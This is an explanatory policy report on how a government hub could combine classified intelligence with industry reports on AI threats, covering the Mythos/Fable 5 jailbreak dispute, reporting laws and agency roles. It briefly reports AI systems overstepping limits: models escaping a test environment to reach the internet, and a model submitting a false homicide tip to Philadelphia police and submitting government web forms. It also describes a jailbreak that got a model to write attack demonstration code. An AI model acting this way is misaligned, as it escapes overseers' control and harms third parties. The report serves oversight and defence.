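# Government hubs for AI threat information: combining classified intelligence with industry reports

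## What a hub for AI threat information combines

A government hub for AI threat information receives reports about attacks on AI systems, misuse of those systems, and software flaws that the systems uncover. It combines information from different sources and warns the people who can act on it. Some of the material comes from intelligence agencies' secret sources, and some from what AI companies see on their own services and in their own tests. Usually neither group can read what the other holds.

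In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency intercepts the internal messages of a hacking group that works for a foreign government. It learns that the group is using a commercial AI model to look for flaws in the software that runs pumps and valves at water utilities. The agency knows who the group is, who pays it and what it is after, but not which accounts it uses, what the model has produced for it, or whether any of the flaws are real.

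Meanwhile, the company that built the model has noticed eleven accounts, all opened in the same fortnight, whose owners keep pasting in pieces of one industrial program and asking where it might crash. Its staff can read those requests and can close the accounts within minutes. But they cannot tell who is behind the accounts, because a foreign intelligence service, a consultancy working for the software's manufacturer and a university course in industrial security would all ask much the same things.

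At the utility, in a town of 20,000, one employee looks after the computers among other duties and has no security clearance. That employee has little use for the group's name, but needs to know which product and version has the flaw, what to disconnect until a fix arrives, and how soon to do it. The manufacturer needs the details of the flaw itself. If nobody combines what the developer knows with what the agency knows, the developer closes the accounts on suspicion and the group opens new ones with another provider, while the agency files a report that nobody at the utility is allowed to read.

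### The classified stream and the industry stream

The agency contributes classified intelligence reports on AI threats, which only people with a security clearance may see. The secrecy protects the source more than the information itself, because a group that discovers someone is reading its messages will change how it sends them. Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, accept that agencies cannot share some intelligence for this reason, but point out that agencies can still pass on what they have learned from running their own well-protected facilities.

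Industry reports come from AI developers, security firms and infrastructure operators. Most of this information is unclassified, but companies guard it too. According to CSET, a firm may not want competitors to learn what its unreleased model can do, and may hesitate to report an incident that would hurt its reputation.

Classified intelligence and industry reports each supply what the other lacks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI but lack both the national security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage the risks to the country. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote that developers need real intelligence to test their theoretical worries against,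 and that agencies need quick, suitably sanitized reports of suspicious behavior to see patterns. She does not say how many attacks would have been stopped by matching the two streams, and outsiders could hardly count them, since half the evidence is secret.

Government and industry already combine their knowledge in one narrow area. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, drawing on specialist knowledge that the company lacks. CSET cites this as a working partnership.

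### Four kinds of information

Both streams carry a mixture, and the same event can produce several kinds of information that belong with different people.

| Kind | What it describes | In the invented water case | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Who is attacking, by what means and against what | The group, its sponsor and its interest in water systems | Intelligence agencies, the developer's security staff |
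| Vulnerability | A weakness in software or in an AI system that an attacker can use | The error in the pump software | The manufacturer first, then every utility that runs the software |
| Capability finding | What a model can do, whoever is using it | Tests in which the model finds such errors without expert help | The developer, government evaluators |
| Incident | Something that has already happened | An intruder stops a pump | The utility, and agencies that help it recover |

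Vulnerabilities and capability findings are easy to confuse because AI models now produce both at once. When Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), a program that gave defenders early access to a powerful model, it described a 27-year-old flaw that the model had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's maintainers needed to know about the flaw and have since fixed it. The model's ability to find it almost unaided was a capability finding, and it remained important after the fix.

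AI incidents can occur without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorized internet access. Analysts at CNAS called it the first publicly known case of its kind. Monitoring foreign hackers would not have given an intelligence agency any warning of it.

Hersman would have companies send a hub patterns of suspicious behavior, high-risk prompts and outputs, capability findings, questions about whether certain knowledge is too dangerous to publish, and evidence of foreign targeting or misuse. She would exclude proprietary information and user logs that identify people. She also leaves out ordinary software flaws, because she expects other bodies to handle them.

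### The agencies

Five parts of the US government each do some of this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, which gives it the widest view of classified intelligence. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, proposes that ODNI combine this intelligence with industry reports. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and defends classified networks. Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has also made the NSA's director responsible for deciding, with the help of classified tests, which AI models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models".

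The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and helps infrastructure operators. President Trump's order directed it to make security tools easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get, so it is the agency closest to the town in the invented case. But Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House left CISA out of the task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

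The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main contact point in government for testing and research, and as the leader of unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is small for that role, with funding of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). The center had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research.

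The Treasury, the finance ministry, is the least obvious member of the group. The June order told its secretary to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and the White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Two days after the launch, WaterISAC notified its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). WaterISAC is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for water utilities, a membership body for exchanging security warnings.

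### The Mythos episode

The closest real parallel to the invented case is the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models in the spring and summer of 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to a group of large organizations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could search their own systems for flaws before attackers had similar tools. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more organizations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

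One of the newcomers was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. The White House soon asked Anthropic to cut the carrier off because of concern about its parent group's business in China, and Anthropic did so at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. This was a crude way for officials to warn a developer about one user, but it worked.

A week after the expansion, the same two parties failed to do anything similar. On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code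 that demonstrated an attack. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday, June 12, officials pressed Anthropic for hours to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without further detail. The formal directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which limit the transfer of technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

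In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company had to work out for itself which report lay behind the order. The government may have known more than it shared. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic told the site that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. If the suspicion was sound, a description of the group might have helped Anthropic's staff decide where to look in the 30 days of Fable customer data that the company was keeping to investigate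 jailbreaks.

The government lacked an agreed measure of how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration attack. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic, which showed Moussouris the report, had an obvious interest in the conclusion that the jailbreak added little. But neither Anthropic nor Axios describes any government test of this before the order went out.

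Missing facts explain only part of the dispute. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Anthropic held that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models over one would halt releases across the industry. A hub could have given both sides the same evidence by Friday morning, but they might still have disagreed about how much risk justified a recall and who should decide.

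There was also no procedure to fall back on. The executive order had given agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models before release, and only ten of those days had passed. Hersman calls the result a "pickup game", in which government and industry made up the rules as they went. They also had no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score what a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. None of the four scores would record who is already using the technique, which an intelligence agency might know.

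The government relented in stages. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The controls ended on June 30. Hersman writes that the models returned that day too, but Anthropic and Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) say access was restored on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

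### Five jobs, and what makes them hard

To handle the water case well, a hub would first need to receive the developer's report of eleven odd accounts, so the developer must know where to send it and think it worth sending. The hub would have to protect both the agency's source and the developer's customers, some of whom may be innocent students. Analysts would then combine the two reports by checking whether the timing and targets of the requests fit what the agency overheard. Someone would have to decide whether to close the accounts now or watch them a little longer to learn what the group has found. The hub would also have to send the employee in the town a warning that they could read and use that day.

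These jobs conflict. A warning that reaches every utility running the pump software has to be unclassified, and the group may learn from it that someone is listening. Sharing the warning only with people who have clearances avoids that risk, but it takes longer and leaves out most of those who need to act. Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow and the number of cleared people small. Cleared staff must also be US citizens, and frontier developers employ many people who are not.

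Trust is harder to arrange than speed or secrecy because most industry reporting is voluntary. After the June order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, according to Nolan. Hersman proposes separating a hub from anyone who might use its data to punish a company. That would reassure developers, but it would also restrict the government when a report warranted taking a model offline the same day, as officials believed one did on June 12.

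## Deciding what is reported, by whom and how fast

The developer in the water case knows of eleven odd accounts, and no law requires it to tell anyone. Nobody has been harmed, and its staff are not sure that the users did anything wrong. Whether a hub learns of the accounts depends on decisions its founders made long before about which events should be reported, by whom, how soon, and how much the first message must contain. The hub will miss the accounts if it asks for too little, and may overlook them among thousands of harmless ones if it asks for everything.

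### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments continually exchange findings and threat intelligence, ideally before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mainly by the affected company's technical, legal and security staff.

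In the water case, the eleven accounts are information to share. If an intruder stops a pump, the utility may have to file an incident report, and disconnecting the pump is part of the response. The distinction between sharing and reporting matters to a hub because the sender runs different risks in each case. According to the Forum, sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. A security analyst with a hunch needs to know that sending it in will not be treated as an admission of fault. An inbox for urgent reports also has to be staffed at all hours, and the Forum warns that a channel for receiving reports does not give anyone the capacity to act on them.

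The Forum's members have run an exchange of their own since March 2025, when they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The pilot takes in Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Whatever they share must fall into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data) and other ways around a model's safeguards.
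- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

The eleven accounts fit this scheme badly because their owners are using the model in the ordinary way against somebody else's pumps, rather than attacking the model itself. The developer could perhaps report the accounts under "capabilities of concern" if the model's answers turned out to be good.

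A company that receives information under the agreement may use it for nine purposes. It may improve its threat detection, safeguards, misuse monitoring and incident response plans. It may also use the information to make models safer during development, test them, do safety research, write internal safety policies and find weaknesses in its own systems. These limits should reassure a company that a rival will not use its disclosure to build a better product. But the list does not include warning the utilities and software manufacturers that a government hub exists to reach.

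The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and practical resources for dealing with misuse. It gives no examples and no count of reports, so outsiders cannot tell how active the exchange is. Because the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments, a federal hub cannot assume that it will see what the six companies tell each other. The exchange also does not yet include xAI or any Chinese developer.

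### What a useful report contains

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) has the most detailed list of what to put in a report. The list is for voluntary reports to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. It has nine groups of questions, and the developer in the water case could answer many of them.

The first item on the checklist is the kind of event: an incident, an attempted attack, scanning, or suspicious activity. The sender then states whether it saw the activity directly or heard of it from another organization, and how confident it is. The developer would report that it saw suspicious activity directly and has not confirmed any harm. Recording the source also keeps the hub from counting the same evidence twice when two companies repeat what one security firm told them.

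The next questions are about detection: how the attacker got in, what revealed the activity, and which internet addresses, file fingerprints and times another organization could look for in its own records. For the eleven accounts, the addresses and times may be the most valuable part of the report, because an intelligence agency could compare them with what it has intercepted.

Other groups of questions cover flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the model and surrounding software involved, the victims' sectors and locations, and wider effects such as damage to suppliers. The rest cover what the company has done about the problem, who it thinks is responsible and how the attack worked. One item is for the hostile prompt and the response that shows it succeeded. CISA wants unpublished demonstrations of an attack to come through its separate vulnerability form, because they are too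 sensitive for the general channel.

CISA accepts reports that leave parts of the checklist blank, so a developer with only a suspicion can still report it. Its staff then check the information, remove identifying details, add what they know and decide whom to tell. They follow the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders use to limit how widely a report may be shared.

The playbook excludes what it calls AI safety topics, meaning risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and leaves companies to handle those under their own procedures. That boundary is awkward for a hub because a cybersecurity incident can become a safety incident, for example when an attack on a water utility makes someone ill.

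### Reporting what a model can do

CISA's checklist suits events, but a finding about a model's capabilities can be alarming before anyone has misused the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a channel for reporting such findings. The channel is loosely modelled on how researchers disclose software flaws, telling the people who can fix a problem before telling the public.

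In one proposal, "finders" send evidence of a dangerous ability to a coordinator. A finder may be the developer's own test team, a contracted evaluator such as METR, an independent researcher or a government tester. The coordinator, preferably a government office, sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", who vary with the risk. The health department might lead on a biological finding, with help from companies that make DNA to order, while the developer would act first if it were losing control of a model.

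In their worked example, a developer finds partway through a training run that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the test result, finds it alarming and takes it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws for patching. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

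Parts of this happened with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but in a different order and with different people in charge. Anthropic picked many of the defenders by inviting them into Project Glasswing, and the White House later left CISA out of its task force. A coordinator might have chosen differently, and would at least have had a reason to look for missing defenders, such as small water utilities.

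The proposal also relied on a reporting duty that no longer exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to give the government certain test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reasons O'Brien and colleagues found for companies to withhold information still apply. Reporting could expose trade secrets, and possessing some findings carries legal risk. For instance, a tester who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets may break the law by receiving them.

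*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a government agency gather information itself rather than leave companies to decide when a finding deserves a report. The agency would regularly interview employees of frontier developers, staff a hotline with people who understand AI emergencies, and place resident inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. In one of the paper's scenarios, employees are worried about a new model but do not know whom to call. Interviews and inspectors would reach such employees without waiting for a reporting trigger, but they would also require many expert staff, a serious obstacle for a body the size of CAISI.

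### The duties in law

Several laws now require some reports. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These companies must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
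- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law reserves this term for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
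- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act has the same four triggers, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Its deadline is much shorter. The act is not yet in force and will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

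The European Union splits reporting between two laws. Article 55 of its AI Act covers serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products, including ordinary software. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is aimed at infrastructure operators, so it concerns the victims of an attack more than the makers of AI.

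| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if danger is imminent | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having reason to believe it occurred; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
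| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Applies from August 2, 2025 |
| EU code of practice | The same, for companies that sign | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act |
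| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Flaw that attackers are exploiting in a digital product, or severe incident affecting its security | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later | Reporting date set for September 11, 2026 |
| US CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident at a covered infrastructure operator, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Binding only under a final CISA rule |

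None of these duties would require anyone to report the eleven accounts to a hub. If the pump manufacturer sells in Europe, it would have to report the flaw once it learned that attackers were exploiting it, but that duty would not apply while a group was still searching for flaws and had not exploited any.

The two state laws also do not require a report until late. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The EU code treats such a theft as a cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days even if no one is hurt. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticizes California's high threshold for catastrophic risk and notes that companies need not tell the state about a specific and substantial danger before it causes harm. California's law does require large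 developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, by default every three months, which may give it some early warning.

A California incident report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. That may be enough for oversight, but it would not help a utility recognize an attacker. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page offers a confidential portal that takes reports from developers and the public. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. The state may share them with the federal government but does not have to, and New York's office has similar discretion.

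Both laws could allow a federal hub to become the main recipient of incident reports. State officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which developers may then follow instead. New York would still want a copy of each report when it goes to the federal authorities. If a hub wrote incident-reporting guidance that met the state standard, it could spare developers some duplicate filings without waiting for Congress.

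Passing reports on can be dangerous, because a description of an unfixed flaw helps anyone who wants to exploit it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the national team that first receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts in other affected countries. It may delay sharing for as long as strictly necessary if it has justified cybersecurity grounds, such as researchers and the manufacturer still coordinating a fix. In exceptional cases, ENISA initially gets only a general description. The manufacturer can ask for this if it knows of no exploitation in other member states, if wider sharing would harm the essential interests of the country concerned, or if sharing would create an imminent high risk. A US hub would need a similar rule, with a named official who decides when the delay ends.

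### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. The model filled out the site's form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026).

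No duty in the table would have required anyone to report this incident. The tip injured nobody, and the model misled the police, not its developer, so the incident meets none of the triggers in California or New York, even if Haiku is large enough to count as a frontier model. It did not cause the kind of serious harm that the EU code lists. The duty in the Cyber Resilience Act applies only if someone exploits a flaw in a product, and nobody did. A false entry in a web form also falls well short of the substantial cyber incident that must be reported under CIRCIA.

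The voluntary channels handle the case little better. The Forum's companies could share it only by interpreting "model autonomy" broadly enough to include filling out a web form. CISA would presumably accept a report of suspicious activity, but much of its checklist concerns an attacker, and this case had none. The model's ability to fill out a form was also not the kind of new capability that O'Brien and colleagues wanted reported to a coordinator.

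A broader law might require developers to report any action on an outside computer system that they did not intend. Such a law would have helped less than it seems, because deadlines usually run from discovery. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, the company discovered it after September 18, and at most 19 of the 81 days passed between discovery and notice. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice at most 16 days sooner. Anthropic might have met a 15-day deadline like California's anyway, if it discovered the tip on September 22 or later.

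An analysis on the California State Assembly's website says the 15 days run from the incident, which would have put the deadline on August 2. The enacted law counts from discovery. Counting from the incident would punish companies for failing to report incidents they did not know about, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for them. It would be more direct to require developers to review the logs of any test on the live internet within a few days, or to label their test traffic so that website owners know whom to call.

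The tip apparently did not divert police resources, according to an Engadget report that Mitchell also relays, and on its own it might not deserve a hub's attention. But Anthropic disclosed in the same report that a model had submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. A hub that collected small failures from several developers could notice that tests with internet access were going wrong across the industry, and ask other developers to check theirs.

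### Choosing the triggers

Once Anthropic had found the tip, it told the police and published an account, apparently without any law requiring it to. Voluntary disclosure worked in that case, but a hub that relies on it depends on each company's willingness to report its own embarrassments. California's legislature found that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information, and a voluntary exchange cannot cover a developer that declines to join.

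The main argument against compulsion, as the Forum puts it, is that companies will say less in an exchange if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would bear such duties, so they have an interest in keeping them light, but the concern is reasonable. One answer is to put the duty only on the company where the incident happened. That company would have to report even if it had already told its peers through the exchange, but a rival that heard about the incident there would not. Companies would also need legal protection for what they send.

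It is harder to decide how broad the reporting trigger should be. O'Brien and colleagues argue that vague definitions cause both too many reports and too few, because some companies report everything to avoid liability while others hold back for fear that a report will fall outside the legal protections. They cite the CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States and has had trouble managing the volume it receives. Few companies train frontier models, so their incident reports alone would probably not overwhelm a hub. Reports about individual users could, because a popular model has millions of users.

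The Forum would leave early signs and near misses to voluntary sharing and keep compulsory reports for well-defined incidents. This is persuasive for material like the eleven accounts, because no legal wording could reliably cover them without also covering the university course. Waiting for harm before requiring a report is much harder to justify when someone has stolen a model's weights or a model has broken out of its test environment. These events are rare, easy to recognize and serious even before anyone gets hurt. A hub should receive compulsory reports of both, without requiring an injury as California and New York do, and rely on voluntary reports for nearly everything else.

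However, the Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company has already found the cause. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by requiring a brief warning first and the details later, and both state laws let a developer amend its report. A hub could do the same. The first notice might cover only what happened, which model was involved, whether the problem is continuing, how sure the company is, who else may be at risk and whom to call. The company could complete CISA's longer checklist once its engineers have had time to investigate.

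For the most urgent cases, even 72 hours is too long. If a 72-hour deadline had started with Amazon's call about the Fable 5 jailbreak, a written report would not have been due until two days after Anthropic switched the models off. A hub needs a phone line that is answered at night and is open to outsiders such as Amazon as well as to the company that built the model.

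## Placing the hub and dividing the work among agencies

In the United States, ODNI, the NSA, CISA and CAISI each have a claim to run a hub that outsiders can phone, even at night. Proposals differ mainly over which agency should lead and what it would have to borrow from the others. Meanwhile, the White House has been dividing up the work itself, through two directives in June 2026 and the appointment of an "AI czar" in October.

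### ODNI as the hub

Rosen and Covino wrote their plan for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, while the White House was still weighing what became the June order. They propose that ODNI combine the reports because it is the natural place to collect classified threat intelligence. CAISI would contribute reports from AI companies and outside evaluators. ODNI would then pass warnings to CISA and the other agencies that defend networks, and open direct channels to industry at several levels of classification.

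In the water case, the developer would tell CAISI about the eleven accounts, since CAISI's staff already test companies' models. ODNI's analysts would match the accounts with the intercepted messages, and CISA would warn the town. Each agency would do something close to its present job, so the plan could start without a new organization. But the report would pass through three agencies before reaching the town, and any of them could delay it or leave out the detail the utility needs.

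Under the plan, ODNI, CAISI and the National Cyber Director would also draw up measurable signs that AI capabilities are nearing a dangerous level, and tie each sign to an agreed response, such as tighter export controls. Officials had no such guide when they used export controls against Anthropic in June. ODNI would also work with the major AI model and cloud companies on an exchange for detecting and disrupting AI agents that attack networks. This might stop the hacking group in the water case from opening new accounts with another provider.

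The weak point is CAISI, which Rosen and Covino acknowledge has most of the government's expertise in frontier AI but lacks the legal authority and money for the job. They want Congress to establish it by statute and give it at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present funding. Without that money, the industry half of the hub would depend on a very small office, and ODNI would probably end up asking the companies for reports itself.

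### A center modelled on counterterrorism

Hersman also looks to the intelligence agencies, but she wants a standing AI Threat Fusion Center with its own cleared staff, secure offices and classified computers. She bases it on the National Counterterrorism Center, a part of ODNI that Congress wrote into law in 2004 so that separate agencies would pool what they knew about terrorists. That center has legal rules for handling information about Americans, and it can bring the NSA's technical specialists together with the CIA's analysts. The AI center would run classified tests of models and exchange reports with companies every day. It would not do any spying or law enforcement, and companies would help govern it.

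Hersman would begin with biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and defenders already have ways to share information about them, at least when it is unclassified. Biological misuse of AI is rare, and companies and government have no established channel for discussing it. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, though she notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A developer that sees a worrying question about a virus may be unable to judge it without knowing what foreign weapons programs have tried, and governments guard that information very closely.

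Such a center would take time to build because it would first need legal authority, secure facilities and agreements on confidentiality and competition law. Hersman does not specify which agency would house it. She hoped officials would include the center in work that a presidential memorandum had ordered within 120 days. Counted from the memorandum's signing on June 5, that period ended on October 3.

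The comparison with counterterrorism is also imperfect. The counterterrorism center mainly combines information that government agencies already hold, whereas much of the evidence about AI misuse belongs to companies that can refuse to share it. A new body would have to win their cooperation without a track record. If it began with biology, it would not at first help the town in the water case. Hersman accepts this because she wants the center to fill gaps and leave most cyber threats to others.

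### An ISAC for AI

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead proposed a membership body, an AI-ISAC, which the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, would set up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, because the government sees AI security as a problem that all industries share. AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert everyone else.

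The AI-ISAC has moved slowly. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a draft memo was still going around the agencies and that he knew of no timetable, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials had several options and were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. He wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do, but he also wanted a design good enough that companies would not build a parallel body later. Duplication is a real concern because the Frontier Model Forum's members already run their own exchange. The administration does not appear to have announced a launch since February.

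IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information technology companies, doubts that AI needs a body of its own. Attackers use AI as one tool among many, according to its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats through the channels ISACs use for sensitive material. Each ISAC also knows how a threat is likely to affect its industry.

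The IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in avoiding a competitor, but it is right about delivery. WaterISAC would be much better than a new AI body at telling a small utility which pump to disconnect. But a water industry group is poorly placed to collect the information, because it cannot see the eleven accounts and its members do not learn early what an unreleased model can do. Hersman adds that ISACs deal with cybersecurity incidents and flaws, and are not set up for classified threats.

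The June dispute also suggests that the lack of a membership body was not the main obstacle to sharing. Officials were already talking to Anthropic by phone, and an AI-ISAC would not have made them share more.

### CISA or CAISI in charge

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside the 16 existing sectors, and make CISA responsible for managing cyber threats to it. The new sector would include frontier models, their weights, data centers and chips. Jessica Maksimov, a co-author of the proposal, argued that CISA has the legal mission, already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries, as Johnson reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). Companies in a designated sector can get federal help, often free, including real-time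 threat intelligence.

CISA is in poor shape to take this on. By June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand people had left, including many of the agency's AI security experts. These figures suggest that somewhat more than 2,000 remain. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that nearly all of CISA's senior career officials are gone and that the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. Andersen, by then acting director, insisted in June that CISA was ready to play a leading part.

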